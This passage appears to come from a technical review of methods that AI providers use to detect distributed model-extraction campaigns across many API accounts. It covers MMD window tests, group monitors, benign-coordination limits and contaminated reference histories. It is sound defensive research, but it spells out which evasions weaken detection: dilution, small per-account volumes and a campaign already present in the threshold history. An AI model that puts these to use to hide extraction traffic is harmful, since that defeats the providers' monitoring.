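A provider without any groups can score a whole window of traffic, such as 1,500 requests in a row. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare the embeddings in such a window with those of past benign requests. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard way to test whether two sets of points come from the same distribution. It needs a similarity k between two requests, which is close to 1 for nearly identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

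MMD² = (average k within the window) + (average k within the benign set) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If the window and the benign set come from the same distribution, a request resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, and the score is about 0. If the window contains many requests on one narrow subject, those requests resemble each other more than they resemble the benign set, and the score rises. The similarity that hides a campaign's requests from an isolation forest therefore raises this score.

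In a simple case, the similarity k is 1 for two requests on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90 percent of the requests in the benign set are about programming and 10 percent are about law, while the window has 80 percent about programming and 20 percent about law. The average similarity is 0.68 within the window, 0.82 within the benign set and 0.74 between them, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02.

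Benign requests in the same window quickly weaken the signal. If a share ρ of the requests comes from an attack, MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window containing only attack requests. The signal falls to 1/100 of that value when the share is 10 percent, and to 1/400 when it is 5 percent.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested this on 14 pairs of attack and benign data. The attack requests included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The benign requests came from public collections such as movie reviews, news articles and medical questions to ChatGPT. They set the threshold without attack data, by comparing 1,000 pairs of benign windows and taking the value that 95 percent of the pairs stayed below.

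The table compares MMD with two older approaches adapted to the same windows. One averages the Mahalanobis distance over the window. This is each request's distance from the centre of the benign data, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction. The other, PRADA, was developed to detect model theft and uses the distances between nearest neighbours.

| Detector | False alarms | Attack share 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
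|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The false-alarm rate was 0.3 percent, although a threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5 percent. The difference probably arises because the detector compares each new window with 20 benign windows and averages the results, so its score varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When the detector compared each new window with only one benign window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3 percent.

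Single requests carried much less information. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.70 on individual attack requests, and DATE, a detector of unusual text, had 0.495, no better than chance. Some older detectors scored whole windows of attack requests as more normal than benign windows. When Liu, Guo and Dong let four of these detectors flag unusually low scores as well as high ones, average detection rose by 23 to 44 percentage points. A tight cluster can also get lower anomaly scores than benign traffic in an isolation forest.

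MMD detects attacks much more often in larger windows. In a test on five of the pairs, with an attack share of 5 percent, it caught 1.2 percent of windows with 100 requests and 74.4 percent of windows with 1,500. Random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of requests, so detection depends on that number times ρ², the square of the attack share. By this rule, an attack share of 1 percent would need about 37,500 requests to be as easy to detect as a share of 5 percent in 1,500. A share of 0.05 percent would need 15 million, and the benign traffic would have to keep the same mix of topics throughout.

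Detection also varied widely across the 14 pairs of data sets. At an attack share of 5 percent, the test caught every window in which Wikipedia-derived text was mixed with IMDB movie reviews. In two pairs whose benign requests were questions about Wikipedia articles, it caught only 4 percent. This resembles swamping, except that whole distributions lie close together rather than single points. Real traffic to a general-purpose model mixes movie reviews, Wikipedia questions and much else, so these pairs probably make the task too easy. When Liu, Guo and Dong had the attacker in one pair choose requests that resembled benign ones, detection fell from 84 to 70 percent at an attack share of 5 percent, but stayed at 100 percent at shares of 10 percent or more.

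### From an unusual window to the accounts in it

An alarm for a window doesn't tell the provider which accounts to investigate. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, address this problem for fake ratings on shopping sites. They first score each period without looking at the accounts. The score d is the distance between the period's ratings and the usual distribution, minus the distance that chance alone would produce. In an honest period d is therefore zero on average. Only then do they give each account u the sum

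S(u) = Σ a(u, t) × d(t)

over all periods t, where a(u, t) is the number of ratings the account gave in that period.

Suppose two accounts each give ten ratings, one per period. If d is 0.2 in all ten of the first account's periods, its score is 2. If the second account rated in one such period and nine honest ones, its score is about 0.2, though it is just as active. Under this method, an account becomes suspicious when it repeatedly rates in periods where something is wrong.

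The test used real Amazon reviews with simulated manipulators. Guo and colleagues kept the fake ratings the same but reused accounts more and more to post them, which raised the AUC from 0.500 to 0.797. In another test, they matched each manipulator with an honest account that had the same activity. Counting ratings was then useless, while the method had an AUC of 0.744, or 0.779 after removing each account's own rating from the evidence against it.

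These are ratings on a five-point scale, not requests to a model. A provider could apply the same idea to each hour's mix of topics, but it would work only if the operator kept using the same accounts. Guo and colleagues exclude disposable accounts from their scope.

### Searching for the group itself

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) is the most detailed public study of the problem on AI traffic. It assumes that the operator of a distillation campaign has removed all payment and network links between its accounts, so the provider has only the text of the requests. From that text, the monitor has to find the group and decide whether it is unusual.

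The data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat has no account names, so Khilar treated each hashed internet address, a scrambled code that stays the same for a given address, as an account. The development data contain about a million messages from 98,331 addresses over 56 weeks, and Khilar used the last 24 weeks for testing. Because Khilar kept improving the monitor on these 24 weeks, good results there could partly reflect tuning. Khilar therefore froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not influenced any design choice.

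Khilar inserted simulated campaigns into this traffic. Each had 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 per account, as many as a typical benign account sends. Most of the prompts came from public data sets, such as MetaMathQA, a collection of AI-generated mathematics problems. The campaign accounts replaced benign ones in windows of 64 to 364 accounts. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and not without it.

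The monitor begins with a fingerprint of each account's topics. It sends several hundred imaginary waves through the space of embeddings, in random directions. Each request sits at some point in a wave's cycle, like the hand of a clock, and contributes an arrow of length 1 that points to that position. The fingerprint is the sum of the arrows for each wave:

ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x))

where φ(x) is the embedding of request x and ω describes the wave. If an account sends ten requests on one narrow subject, the arrows point the same way and their sum has a length of about 10. If the subjects are unrelated, the arrows mostly cancel, and the length is about 3.

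Next, the monitor compares each account with recent traffic, because some topics are always popular. It subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of ordinary requests from the previous four weeks would have on average, and divides by the usual variation:

y = Σ^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n

Here n is the number of requests from the account, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance (a table of how the numbers vary together) for one ordinary request. The result y describes how the account's topics differ from everybody else's. Its direction reflects which topics the account favours, and its length reflects how strongly it favours them.

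The monitor then compares each pair of accounts by multiplying their deviations number by number and adding up the products. The sum is large when the two accounts deviate in the same direction and close to zero when their deviations have nothing in common. These sums fill a matrix C with one row and one column per account.

The monitor calculates the matrix's top eigenvector to find a group without testing every possible one. The eigenvector assigns each account a weight, and these weights maximize the total weighted agreement for a given overall size of the weights. Accounts that agree with many others get large weights. The candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that has half of the weight.

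Finally, the monitor pools the group's requests and measures their concentration S at two scales. The coarse scale picks up broad topics, and the fine scale picks up near-copies. For independent requests, S is 1. The group's score is

T = log S(coarse) − log S(fine)

so a group that shares a topic without repeating itself scores high. If the score exceeds a threshold based on past weeks, the monitor raises an alarm.

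A calculation in Khilar's appendix shows that spreading the same requests over more accounts does not weaken the group's signal. Suppose a campaign's pooled requests have a concentration of 21. If the operator divides them at random among 50 accounts, each account alone has a concentration of 1 + 20/50 = 1.4, close to that of an ordinary user. But each account also shares 0.4 with each of the other 49, which adds 19.6 and restores the total of 21. Comparing the accounts therefore recovers the evidence that is lost when each is examined alone, whereas in an isolation forest the accounts in a campaign mask one another.

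### Removing each account's self-term

The first version of the monitor was easy to mislead because it included the diagonal of the matrix C, which compares each account with itself. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of that account's deviation, so it is large for anyone who asks about a single subject all week, whether or not anybody else does.

A chemistry student might have a deviation of length 3 that has nothing in common with anyone else's, which gives a self-term of 9. If four campaign accounts have deviations of length 1, all in the same direction, every comparison within the campaign, including the self-terms, gives 1. The most agreement the eigenvector can capture is 9 from the student and 4 from the campaign, so it selects the student, even though the student isn't coordinating with anyone.

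Khilar therefore divides every deviation by its length and deletes the self-terms, a step called hollowing:

R = Δ^(−1/2) (YYᵀ − Δ) Δ^(−1/2)

Y contains every account's deviations minus the week's average deviation, and Δ contains only the self-terms. If we ignore the subtraction of the average, the student's total in the example drops to 0 without the self-terms, while each campaign account still agrees with three others and has a total of 3, so the eigenvector now identifies the campaign.

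Hollowing also helps against dilution, in which an operator mixes ordinary requests into each account's traffic. If half of the requests are ordinary, the campaign's deviations are half as long and its total in the original matrix falls from 4 to 1, far behind the student's 9. The direction stays about the same, however, so in the hollowed matrix the total is still close to 3. (The ordinary requests do add some random variation, which lowers it a little.)

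On real traffic in the development weeks, the monitor caught 46 to 48 percent of diluted campaigns with the hollowed matrix, compared with 0 to 2 percent with the original one. Removing each account's own contribution also improved Guo and colleagues' results for fake ratings, though by much less.

### What the monitors caught

In the development weeks, monitors that score accounts one at a time caught at most 1 percent of campaigns, as did a method that combines the accounts' separate results and another that searches for dense blocks of accounts and topics. This is unsurprising, since each campaign account sends only 33 requests a week, too few to stand out.

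The group monitor without hollowing, which Khilar calls the two-scale test, caught 93 percent of campaigns that used generated mathematics problems (79 to 93 percent in repeated runs) and 62 percent of those that used generated programming tasks. It caught only 1 percent of campaigns that used prompts from Alpaca, a data set that covers many topics, because those prompts had no common direction. The MMD test for traffic windows caught 60 percent of the mathematics campaigns, but it raised false alarms far more often than intended in this realistic traffic.

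The table gives the results for the 17 untouched weeks. It covers the two-scale test, the hollowed version, and a multi-group version that scores up to 20 groups from the hollowed matrix and keeps the highest score. It also covers the volume scan, a much simpler method that looks for topics with a sudden rise in requests. In the diluted campaigns, half of the prompts came from real users.

| Traffic | Campaign | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-group | Volume scan |
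|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of 64–252 accounts | Mathematics | 86% | 100% | 97% | 61% |
| | Diluted | 0% | 57% | 0% | 37% |
| Same, with another embedding model | Mathematics | 86% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| | Diluted | 0% | 89% | 0% | 9% |
| Whole weeks, 260–469 accounts | Mathematics | 90% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| | Diluted | 0% | 96% | 0% | 51% |

The three group monitors caught 86 to 100 percent of undiluted campaigns on data that had not influenced their design. Of these, only the hollowed version also caught diluted campaigns. It caught 50 to 96 percent of them overall, and 50 to 57 percent in the smaller windows over three repetitions. The volume scan caught some diluted campaigns too, but it raised more false alarms than the hollowed version in two of the three settings. The three group monitors caught at most 4 percent of campaigns made up entirely of real users' prompts with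 useful topics over-represented.

When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. However, it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts, which is enough to start an investigation but not to shut the campaign down.

The score responds to groups of accounts that concentrate on a topic ordinary traffic rarely covers. Khilar had designed it to recognise generated data, which covers a topic evenly without the near-copies common among real users, but that does not explain its results. In the same comparison, the test caught 94 percent of campaigns that used mathematics questions written by people and 79 percent of those that used generated ones.

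Khilar's comparison does not include an isolation forest, but masking would probably be severe in one built on a table of these accounts. The 50 campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of each window. Each tree would usually sample 256 rows, or all rows in smaller windows, so it would contain about 35 to 50 campaign accounts. The poor results of the per-account monitors are consistent with this prediction, but those monitors work differently from an isolation forest, so the prediction still needs a direct test.

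The data also differ somewhat from real API traffic. WildChat contains consumer chats, and IP addresses only roughly correspond to accounts. Hundreds of people at a university may share one address, and someone using a VPN (a service that hides a user's real address) may appear under several. Khilar excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests a week from the main tests, but a patient operator might stay below that number.

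### Small campaigns among many accounts

Fifty accounts are 20 percent of a window of 250 but only 0.05 percent of a service with 100,000. To study smaller shares, Khilar pooled accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 requests. The last column of the table shows how often the campaign's true group would have exceeded the threshold if the two-scale test had been given that group directly.

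| Accounts | Campaign share | Two-scale | Multi-group | True group above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two-scale test stopped finding the campaign, even though the campaign was as unusual as before. With the hollowed matrix, campaign accounts had an average agreement of 0.61 (on a scale where 1 means identical directions), well above the roughly 0.08 needed to stand out from random noise among 10,000 accounts. But groups of ordinary users agreed even more strongly, so the campaign ranked fourth, or ninth when diluted. The multi-group version checks groups further down the ranking, so it still found undiluted campaigns, but its detection rate for diluted ones fell to 17 percent.

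These rates are too optimistic for a real service because Khilar set the thresholds on the same campaign-free data used in the test. With thresholds set in advance, the best version of the multi-group monitor had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent instead of the intended 1 percent. In the tests with campaign shares of 2.5 percent or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping to the intended false-alarm rate.

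The campaign's share thus has opposite effects on the two kinds of detector. Masking affects an isolation forest when the share is large. At 0.05 percent masking is rare, but the forest can still detect only accounts that look unusual individually, and accounts that imitate ordinary users don't. A group monitor can detect a campaign whose accounts each look ordinary, but the campaign has to stand out among all the other groups on the service, and a large service has more of them.

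### From a few accounts to the rest

The search becomes much easier if the provider already knows part of the campaign, for example from a shared credit card. Khilar started with 30 percent of the campaign accounts and added the 50 accounts that agreed with them most in the hollowed matrix. The resulting group included 96 to 100 percent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, though Khilar assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

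A follow-up a month later dropped the text altogether. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. Suppose eight copies of a script share 40 accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer, and sends the next request through another account. Any one account is busy at irregular times, but the total number of requests in progress stays close to eight, because whenever one account falls idle another soon becomes busy. A simple ratio measures this turn-taking:

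R = (variance of the total number of requests in progress) / (sum of the variances for the single accounts)

For 40 independent customers, the variances add, so R is 1. If the eight scripts are each busy 80 percent of the time and choose accounts at random, R is about 0.2. Like the agreement between topics, R is a property of the group and can't be determined from any single account's score.

Khilar used patterns of this kind to extend a list of known campaign accounts. Given 20 percent of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, the method ranked the remaining accounts against hundreds or thousands of unrelated ones. The AUC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for several common ways of distributing requests. It was lower for others, and for AI agents that used one account per task it was 0.5, no better than chance.

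In a test with 742 accounts, the group that was easiest to complete, with an AUC of 1.00, was a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, rather than a campaign.

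## When ordinary users look coordinated

If a group detector flags a company that spreads its work over ten accounts, it has correctly detected coordination, but the flag is a false alarm because the company isn't misusing the API. This is the group-level counterpart of swamping, since a whole group of ordinary users resembles a campaign.

### The most distinctive benign group

Ordinary users often form groups. Khilar's examples are hundreds of students working on the same problems for a homework deadline, and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. A search for the most coordinated group in a week's traffic will therefore always find one, even when there is no campaign. A campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive benign group that week. Khilar calls this condition the benign-coordination barrier.

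Let ψ(G) be the score of a group G, and α the false-alarm rate that the provider accepts. The barrier B is the score for which

Pr(highest ψ(G) among the week's benign groups ≤ B) = 1 − α

If α is 1 percent, the top benign group exceeds B in one week out of 100, and a campaign raises an alarm only if it scores above B. In populations of 250 accounts without a campaign, the two-scale test had a median score of 1.27 and a 99th percentile of 3.28. A campaign with a score of 3 would therefore usually outscore the top benign group but still go undetected.

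Khilar concedes that this nearly restates what a threshold is. The definition is useful because B depends only on benign traffic, so a provider can measure B before seeing a campaign.

A single tight group of benign users can hide an attack. In Khilar's simulation of queries to an image classifier, some benign users belonged to groups of ten accounts that sent half their queries to one narrow region of the data. Detectors based on the queries' locations caught every attack when there were no such groups, but none when there was about one group per 100 accounts. The benign groups had a concentration of 83 to 159, compared with 26 to 30 for the attacks and 1 for independent queries.

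The two-scale test's threshold fell from 3.28 with 250 accounts to 2.95 with 10,000, although one would expect the barrier to rise with the size of the service. If a week contains ν benign groups on average and their scores are independent, only a share of about α/ν of them may exceed the threshold. For α = 1 percent, that is one group in 1,000 when there are ten groups and one in 100,000 when there are 1,000. Khilar built the larger populations from accounts of different weeks, which removes most of the coordination among people who were active at the same time, so a real service of that size could still have a higher barrier.

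### Customers who test models

Khilar also simulated a customer testing the model on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and inserted these evaluation runs into the traffic. Runs from 3 or 10 accounts triggered the two-scale test in 79 to 80 percent of the development weeks, as often as distillation did. Runs of MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects and so has no concentrated topic, triggered it in only 2 to 7 percent.

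The result was similar in the 17 later weeks that had not influenced the design:

| Monitor | Mathematics campaign, 50 accounts | Evaluation run, 10 accounts | Evaluation run, 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-group | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Volume scan | 61% | 46% | 46% |

The hollowed version looks for many accounts that agree with one another, so it flags a run from three accounts less often. This advantage disappears with ten accounts.

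In the same setting, these monitors had false-alarm rates of about 2 percent on consumer chats without the inserted runs. But API customers probably test models much more often than chat app users do. If one week in ten contained a GSM8K run and 80 percent of those runs caused an alarm, the false-alarm rate would rise by about 8 percentage points.

### A limit on every test that sees only the requests

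The provider could raise the threshold until evaluation runs no longer cause alarms, but it would then miss any campaign that scores no higher than those runs. A better score might separate the benign runs from the campaigns, unless their requests are alike in every respect.

Khilar's Proposition 1 covers that case. Suppose a benign group of the campaign's size appears in a week with probability π. When it appears, its requests follow the same joint distribution as the campaign's and are independent of the rest of the week's traffic. Then any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α detects the campaign with a probability of at most

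α/π

Let d be the probability that the test raises an alarm in a week that contains the benign group. These weeks alone contribute πd to the false-alarm rate, so πd ≤ α and d ≤ α/π. A week with the campaign looks exactly like a week with the benign group, so the test also detects the campaign with probability d.

For example, suppose the benign group appears in 100 of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, so π is 10 percent. A test with α = 1 percent may raise at most ten false alarms in total. Even if all ten fall in weeks with the benign group, the test fires in only 10 percent of those weeks, so it detects at most 10 percent of campaigns. To detect 90 percent, the provider would have to accept a false-alarm rate of at least 9 percent.

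The proof applies however the test works, whether it is an isolation forest, a classifier trained on labelled attacks or a language model that reads every prompt. But its assumption is strong, because "joint distribution" includes the wording of the requests, their order and their division among the accounts. The evaluation runs do not fully meet this assumption, since the hollowed monitor treats a run from three accounts differently from a campaign. The bound is also uninformative when the benign group is rarer than the accepted false alarms, because α/π is then above 100 percent.

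Watching for longer can help. If the benign group turned up independently in one week out of ten, it would almost never appear in twelve weeks in a row, whereas a persistent campaign would. (A company that evaluates models every week would, too.) For a campaign whose weekly scores differ only slightly from those of benign weeks, Khilar estimates the average time to detection as

ln(1/α)/D weeks

where D, the relative entropy, measures how much the distribution of scores changes when the campaign is present. With α = 1 percent, this gives about nine weeks for D = 0.5 and 92 weeks for D = 0.05. If D is zero, waiting does not help.

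Blending in can also greatly reduce the operator's benefit. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each simulated distillation campaign would have collected. An easily detected campaign improved the model's score on mathematics problems by 10.4 percentage points, while no campaign that evaded every detector improved it by more than 4.4 points. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one benchmark. Another model, which already had most of the skill, learned as much from campaigns diluted with ordinary prompts as from undiluted ones.

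Guo and colleagues describe a similar limit in detecting fake ratings. If manipulators and honest accounts collect evidence with the same distribution over time, their scores have the same distribution too, and the method cannot separate them. Guo and colleagues also note that a distorted rating does not by itself establish coordination, intent or responsibility.

A provider can get around the limit by using evidence beyond the requests it passively receives. Khilar proposes slowing down a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations where about half the campaign's accounts were in the flagged group, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, and campaigns that did not lost 40 percent of their throughput. However, an honest team with a shared work queue also moves its work when some of its accounts slow down, and it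 set off the test in 82 to 98 percent of runs.

### Measuring benign coordination

The provider can measure how coordinated its ordinary traffic is. Khilar divides the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix, which reflects the strongest agreement among accounts, by its value after shuffling the requests among the accounts. A ratio of 1 means that accounts agree no more than they would by chance.

The ratio rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later weeks, although both periods come from the same public source. Detection of diluted campaigns fell from 21 percent to zero for the two-scale test and from about 40 percent to zero for the multi-group version, while the hollowed version did slightly better than before. With the second embedding model, the ratio was higher, at 3.06, yet the hollowed version did better still. The ratio is therefore a useful warning that traffic has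 changed, but it does not predict how well a particular monitor will do.

### Evidence from social media

Researchers have studied benign coordination for longer on social media, where governments and others use networks of accounts to spread propaganda. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) uses the term "organic synchronization" for users who come to behave alike without explicit coordination. Posts differ from requests to a model, so this research can show how ordinary users come to look coordinated, but not how common this is in API traffic.

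In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier to distinguish ten Twitter disinformation campaigns from four legitimate communities, including members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament. It used features such as how many accounts shared the same link within a minute. When the campaigns and communities were in its training data, 98.5 percent of its alarms were correct. When they were not, 60.2 percent were correct, though it still detected 87.7 percent of campaign activity. Three of the ten days with the most frequent false alarms had an obvious cause. On two, members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address or the president's declaration of a national emergency, and on the third, members of the UK Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday.

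Comparison with ordinary users can also overturn a finding of coordination. An earlier study had reported strategic interaction among the propaganda accounts of thirteen states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) compared such accounts with ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. Accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed linked to Qatari ones, but the links were not significantly stronger than those among ordinary users (p = 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies). No pair of states showed a significant link.

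The closest parallel to the barrier is in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026), which examined 26 known propaganda operations together with ordinary accounts. The study built a separate network for each type of activity, such as using the same hashtag or reposting the same post. After allowing for each account's daily rhythm, it found a significantly dense group in 190 of 199 networks. In only 112 of them did the group contain more of the operation's accounts than chance would explain.

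Their theory describes when one coordinated group stands out from otherwise independent accounts. For a small group of k accounts among n, an eigenvector method works once the average score of the group's pairs exceeds

√n/(k − 1)

which is about 2 for 50 accounts among 10,000. When they combined all the types of activity, 18 to 23 of the 26 operations were easy to detect by this theory. Yet typically only 4 to 22 percent of the accounts that the method returned belonged to the operation. The rest were mostly ordinary users, and the returned groups were 1.5 to 3.8 times as strongly coordinated as the operations. The theory fails here because it assumes that there is no other coordinated group.

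Iannucci and colleagues also tried to adjust for viral posts, which many people react to at the same moment. The adjustment removed much of the apparent coordination among ordinary users, but also much of the coordination in the propaganda. Half of the networks then showed no measurable signal from the operation, though this was partly because the data contained only a sample of ordinary users.

False alarms may fall mainly on particular communities. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted fictional campaigns written by a language model into real posts from 195 Telegram channels and compared the posts' embeddings. A threshold set to catch 80 percent of a campaign's channels flagged at most 0.3 percent of ordinary channels when each campaign channel pushed its message four times a day. When each pushed it once a day, the threshold for the hardest campaign flagged 16.6 percent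 of ordinary channels. It flagged 29 percent of channels that collect open-source intelligence and 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels, though some of the groups were small. The detector mostly confused campaigns with channels that repeat the same sources.

When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the ordinary channels with simulated ones written by a language model, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. The simulated channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in this test, which explains part of the drop. The result suggests that campaigns will become harder to find as more people let AI write for them, and the same could happen in API traffic if AI agents write more of the requests.

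The normal level of repetition also varies between populations. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) looked for accounts on X that mostly post wordings shared by several accounts. In one month, 63.0 percent of the Chinese-language accounts in their data did this, compared with 10.7 percent of the Japanese-language ones. X later suspended nearly all the Chinese-language accounts the researchers identified over two years, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates. But a provider that calibrated a monitor on one population could get a very different number of alarms from another.

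### When the campaign is part of the history

Group monitors need a recent record of normal traffic. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, caused false alarms in 12 percent of later weeks instead of 1 percent. Artificial "normal" weeks built from randomly mixed accounts do not work either, because the mixing breaks up the homework groups and company teams that the threshold has to allow for. Khilar therefore calibrated the thresholds on whole weeks of past traffic.

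If a campaign is already active in those weeks, its traffic becomes part of "normal". Its topics enter the average against which the monitor compares each account, so the campaign's accounts deviate less. Its scores also enter the record of past scores and raise the threshold. This is a counterpart of masking over time, in which a campaign's earlier traffic hides its later traffic. Detection in the 17 later weeks fell sharply:

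| Monitor | Clean history | Campaign in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowed | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-group | 89% | 0% |
| Two-scale, all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Two-scale, last eight weeks | 79% | 32% |

A longer history offers little protection. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so ten of 1,000 past scores may lie above it. If 30 of the 1,000 come from a campaign and are higher than all the benign ones, the threshold lies among the campaign's scores. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to all the monitors in the study.

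Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse the same effect for single points. Their test compares a new point's score with n reference scores:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high)/(1 + n)

and flags the point if p is at most α. Suppose there are 999 reference accounts and a new attacker scores higher than all the benign ones. With a clean reference set, p is 1/1,000, or 0.1 percent, and the test flags the attacker at α = 1 percent. If 20 of the 999 are earlier attackers with even higher scores, p rises to 2.1 percent and the new attacker escapes.

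It has been proved that when a test compares accounts with a reference set, attackers in that set usually make the test too cautious, as long as they tend to score higher than benign accounts. A masked cluster in an isolation forest can violate this condition, because its attackers may score lower than benign accounts. Benign accounts then look more unusual by comparison, and the false-alarm rate rises.

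To fix this, Bashari and colleagues have people check the highest-scoring reference points and remove only the real outliers. In the example, checking the top 50 accounts would remove the 20 attackers and bring p back to 0.1 percent. Deleting all 50 without checking would also remove the 30 most unusual benign accounts, and about 4 percent of new benign accounts would then trigger alarms instead of 1 percent. The method assumes nobody contaminates the data deliberately. For a group monitor, reviewers would also have to judge whole groups of accounts, which is harder than checking single ones.

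Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference data and past scores alongside the recent ones, and checking how the thresholds drift. In a test on the development weeks, the detection rate was 95 percent with a clean history and 12 percent with a contaminated one. Using a frozen reference from early weeks raised the rate under contamination to 44 percent, but with a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent, because old data no longer match what people ask about. A check for a growing gap between scores based on frozen and recent data detected the contamination only 3 percent of the time.

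Another approach adds a second source of evidence. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) describes a detector for propaganda accounts whose training data includes some of those accounts. The detector uses a language model to read each user's posts, then corrects the behavioural scores with the model's answers. It outperformed other methods on five data sets. This approach would be harder to apply to the data-analyst prompts of a distillation campaign, because their text looks ordinary.

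### How far the parallel with isolation forests goes

| | Isolation forest | Group detector |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts resemble one another | Harder to detect | Easier to detect |
| Campaign's share of the data grows | More masking | Stronger signal |
| Data split into smaller samples | Less masking | Signal disappears |
| Honest users resemble the campaign | Missed attacks or false alarms | Missed attacks or false alarms |
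| Campaign in the reference data | Longer paths for similar accounts | Higher threshold |

The first three rows concern masking in its original sense. An isolation forest works better when a tree contains only one campaign account. But when Khilar split a population into small windows with one campaign account in each, every group detector failed in all 352 tests.

The parallel between isolation forests and group detectors is closer for swamping. Three honest customers near a lone attacker can hide the attacker from an isolation forest, and one tight group of honest users can hide a campaign from a group detector. In both cases, loosening the threshold causes false alarms among the honest users.

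Contaminated data also affect both detectors, but freezing the reference data causes a different problem in each. A group monitor that keeps using old data raises more false alarms as users' interests change. An isolation forest built only from traffic that predates the campaign contains none of the campaign's accounts. With a single feature, it could never rank an attacker as the most anomalous account if the attacker's value fell between those of two groups of customers.

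Proposition 1 applies to both, whatever the sample size or scoring method. The provider can loosen the bound by using information from outside the requests to rule out more benign groups. Suppose a matching evaluation run appears in 10 percent of weeks, which limits detection to 10 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the provider verifies most of the customers behind these runs and excludes their accounts, leaving unexplained runs in only 2 percent of weeks, the limit rises to 50 percent.

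## What deployed systems and provider reports show

LinkedIn and Indeed have described using isolation forests against automated abuse of their websites. AI providers have described the campaigns they stopped, but say much less about the detectors they used.

### Automated accounts on LinkedIn

*Preventing Abuse Using Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Verbus, 2021) reported that LinkedIn used isolation forests in five areas: invitations, messages, InMails (another type of message), searches and profile scraping (copying members' profiles in bulk).

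LinkedIn often has little evidence that a single account is fake. According to Verbus, the company's techniques still catch groups of camouflaged accounts because they share patterns of behaviour. This is surprising, since similar accounts should be harder for an isolation forest to detect.

Verbus's charts, which plot accounts by anomaly score and number of actions, suggest an explanation. On a normal day, one cluster consists of real members who use automation tools, and one example shows about 30 actions at a constant rate. On the day of a major attack, a group of fake accounts also appears. Hardly anyone clicks at a constant rate, so a feature that measured regularity would place all automated accounts far from ordinary members. A cluster there can keep its high scores if only a few of its accounts are sampled for each tree. The forest would still score accounts one at a time, and an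 analyst would see the group only by looking at many scores together. Verbus does not list the features or the sample size, so this explanation is a guess.

The charts also show that real members who use automation tools can get high scores, as fake accounts do, so a high score doesn't reveal who is behind an account. LinkedIn uses the forest's direct output only to measure the amount of automation. It uses the most confident outliers as training examples for supervised classifiers, and it monitors those classifiers and members' appeals for unfairness. A false alarm from the forest therefore does not directly restrict a member. But if masking hides a campaign from the forest, the classifiers get no examples of that campaign from the forest.

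LinkedIn has people review a random sample of flagged accounts to estimate precision, the share that are abusive. It estimates the detection rate by checking what share of already suspected accounts the forest flags. It finds some of those accounts with simple rules, so the estimate can leave out abuse that both the rules and the forest miss. If the rules find 1,000 accounts and the forest flags 900 of them, the detection rate appears to be 90 percent, even if both have missed another 5,000 abusive accounts. Verbus publishes neither the precision nor the detection rate.

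### Automated job applications on Indeed

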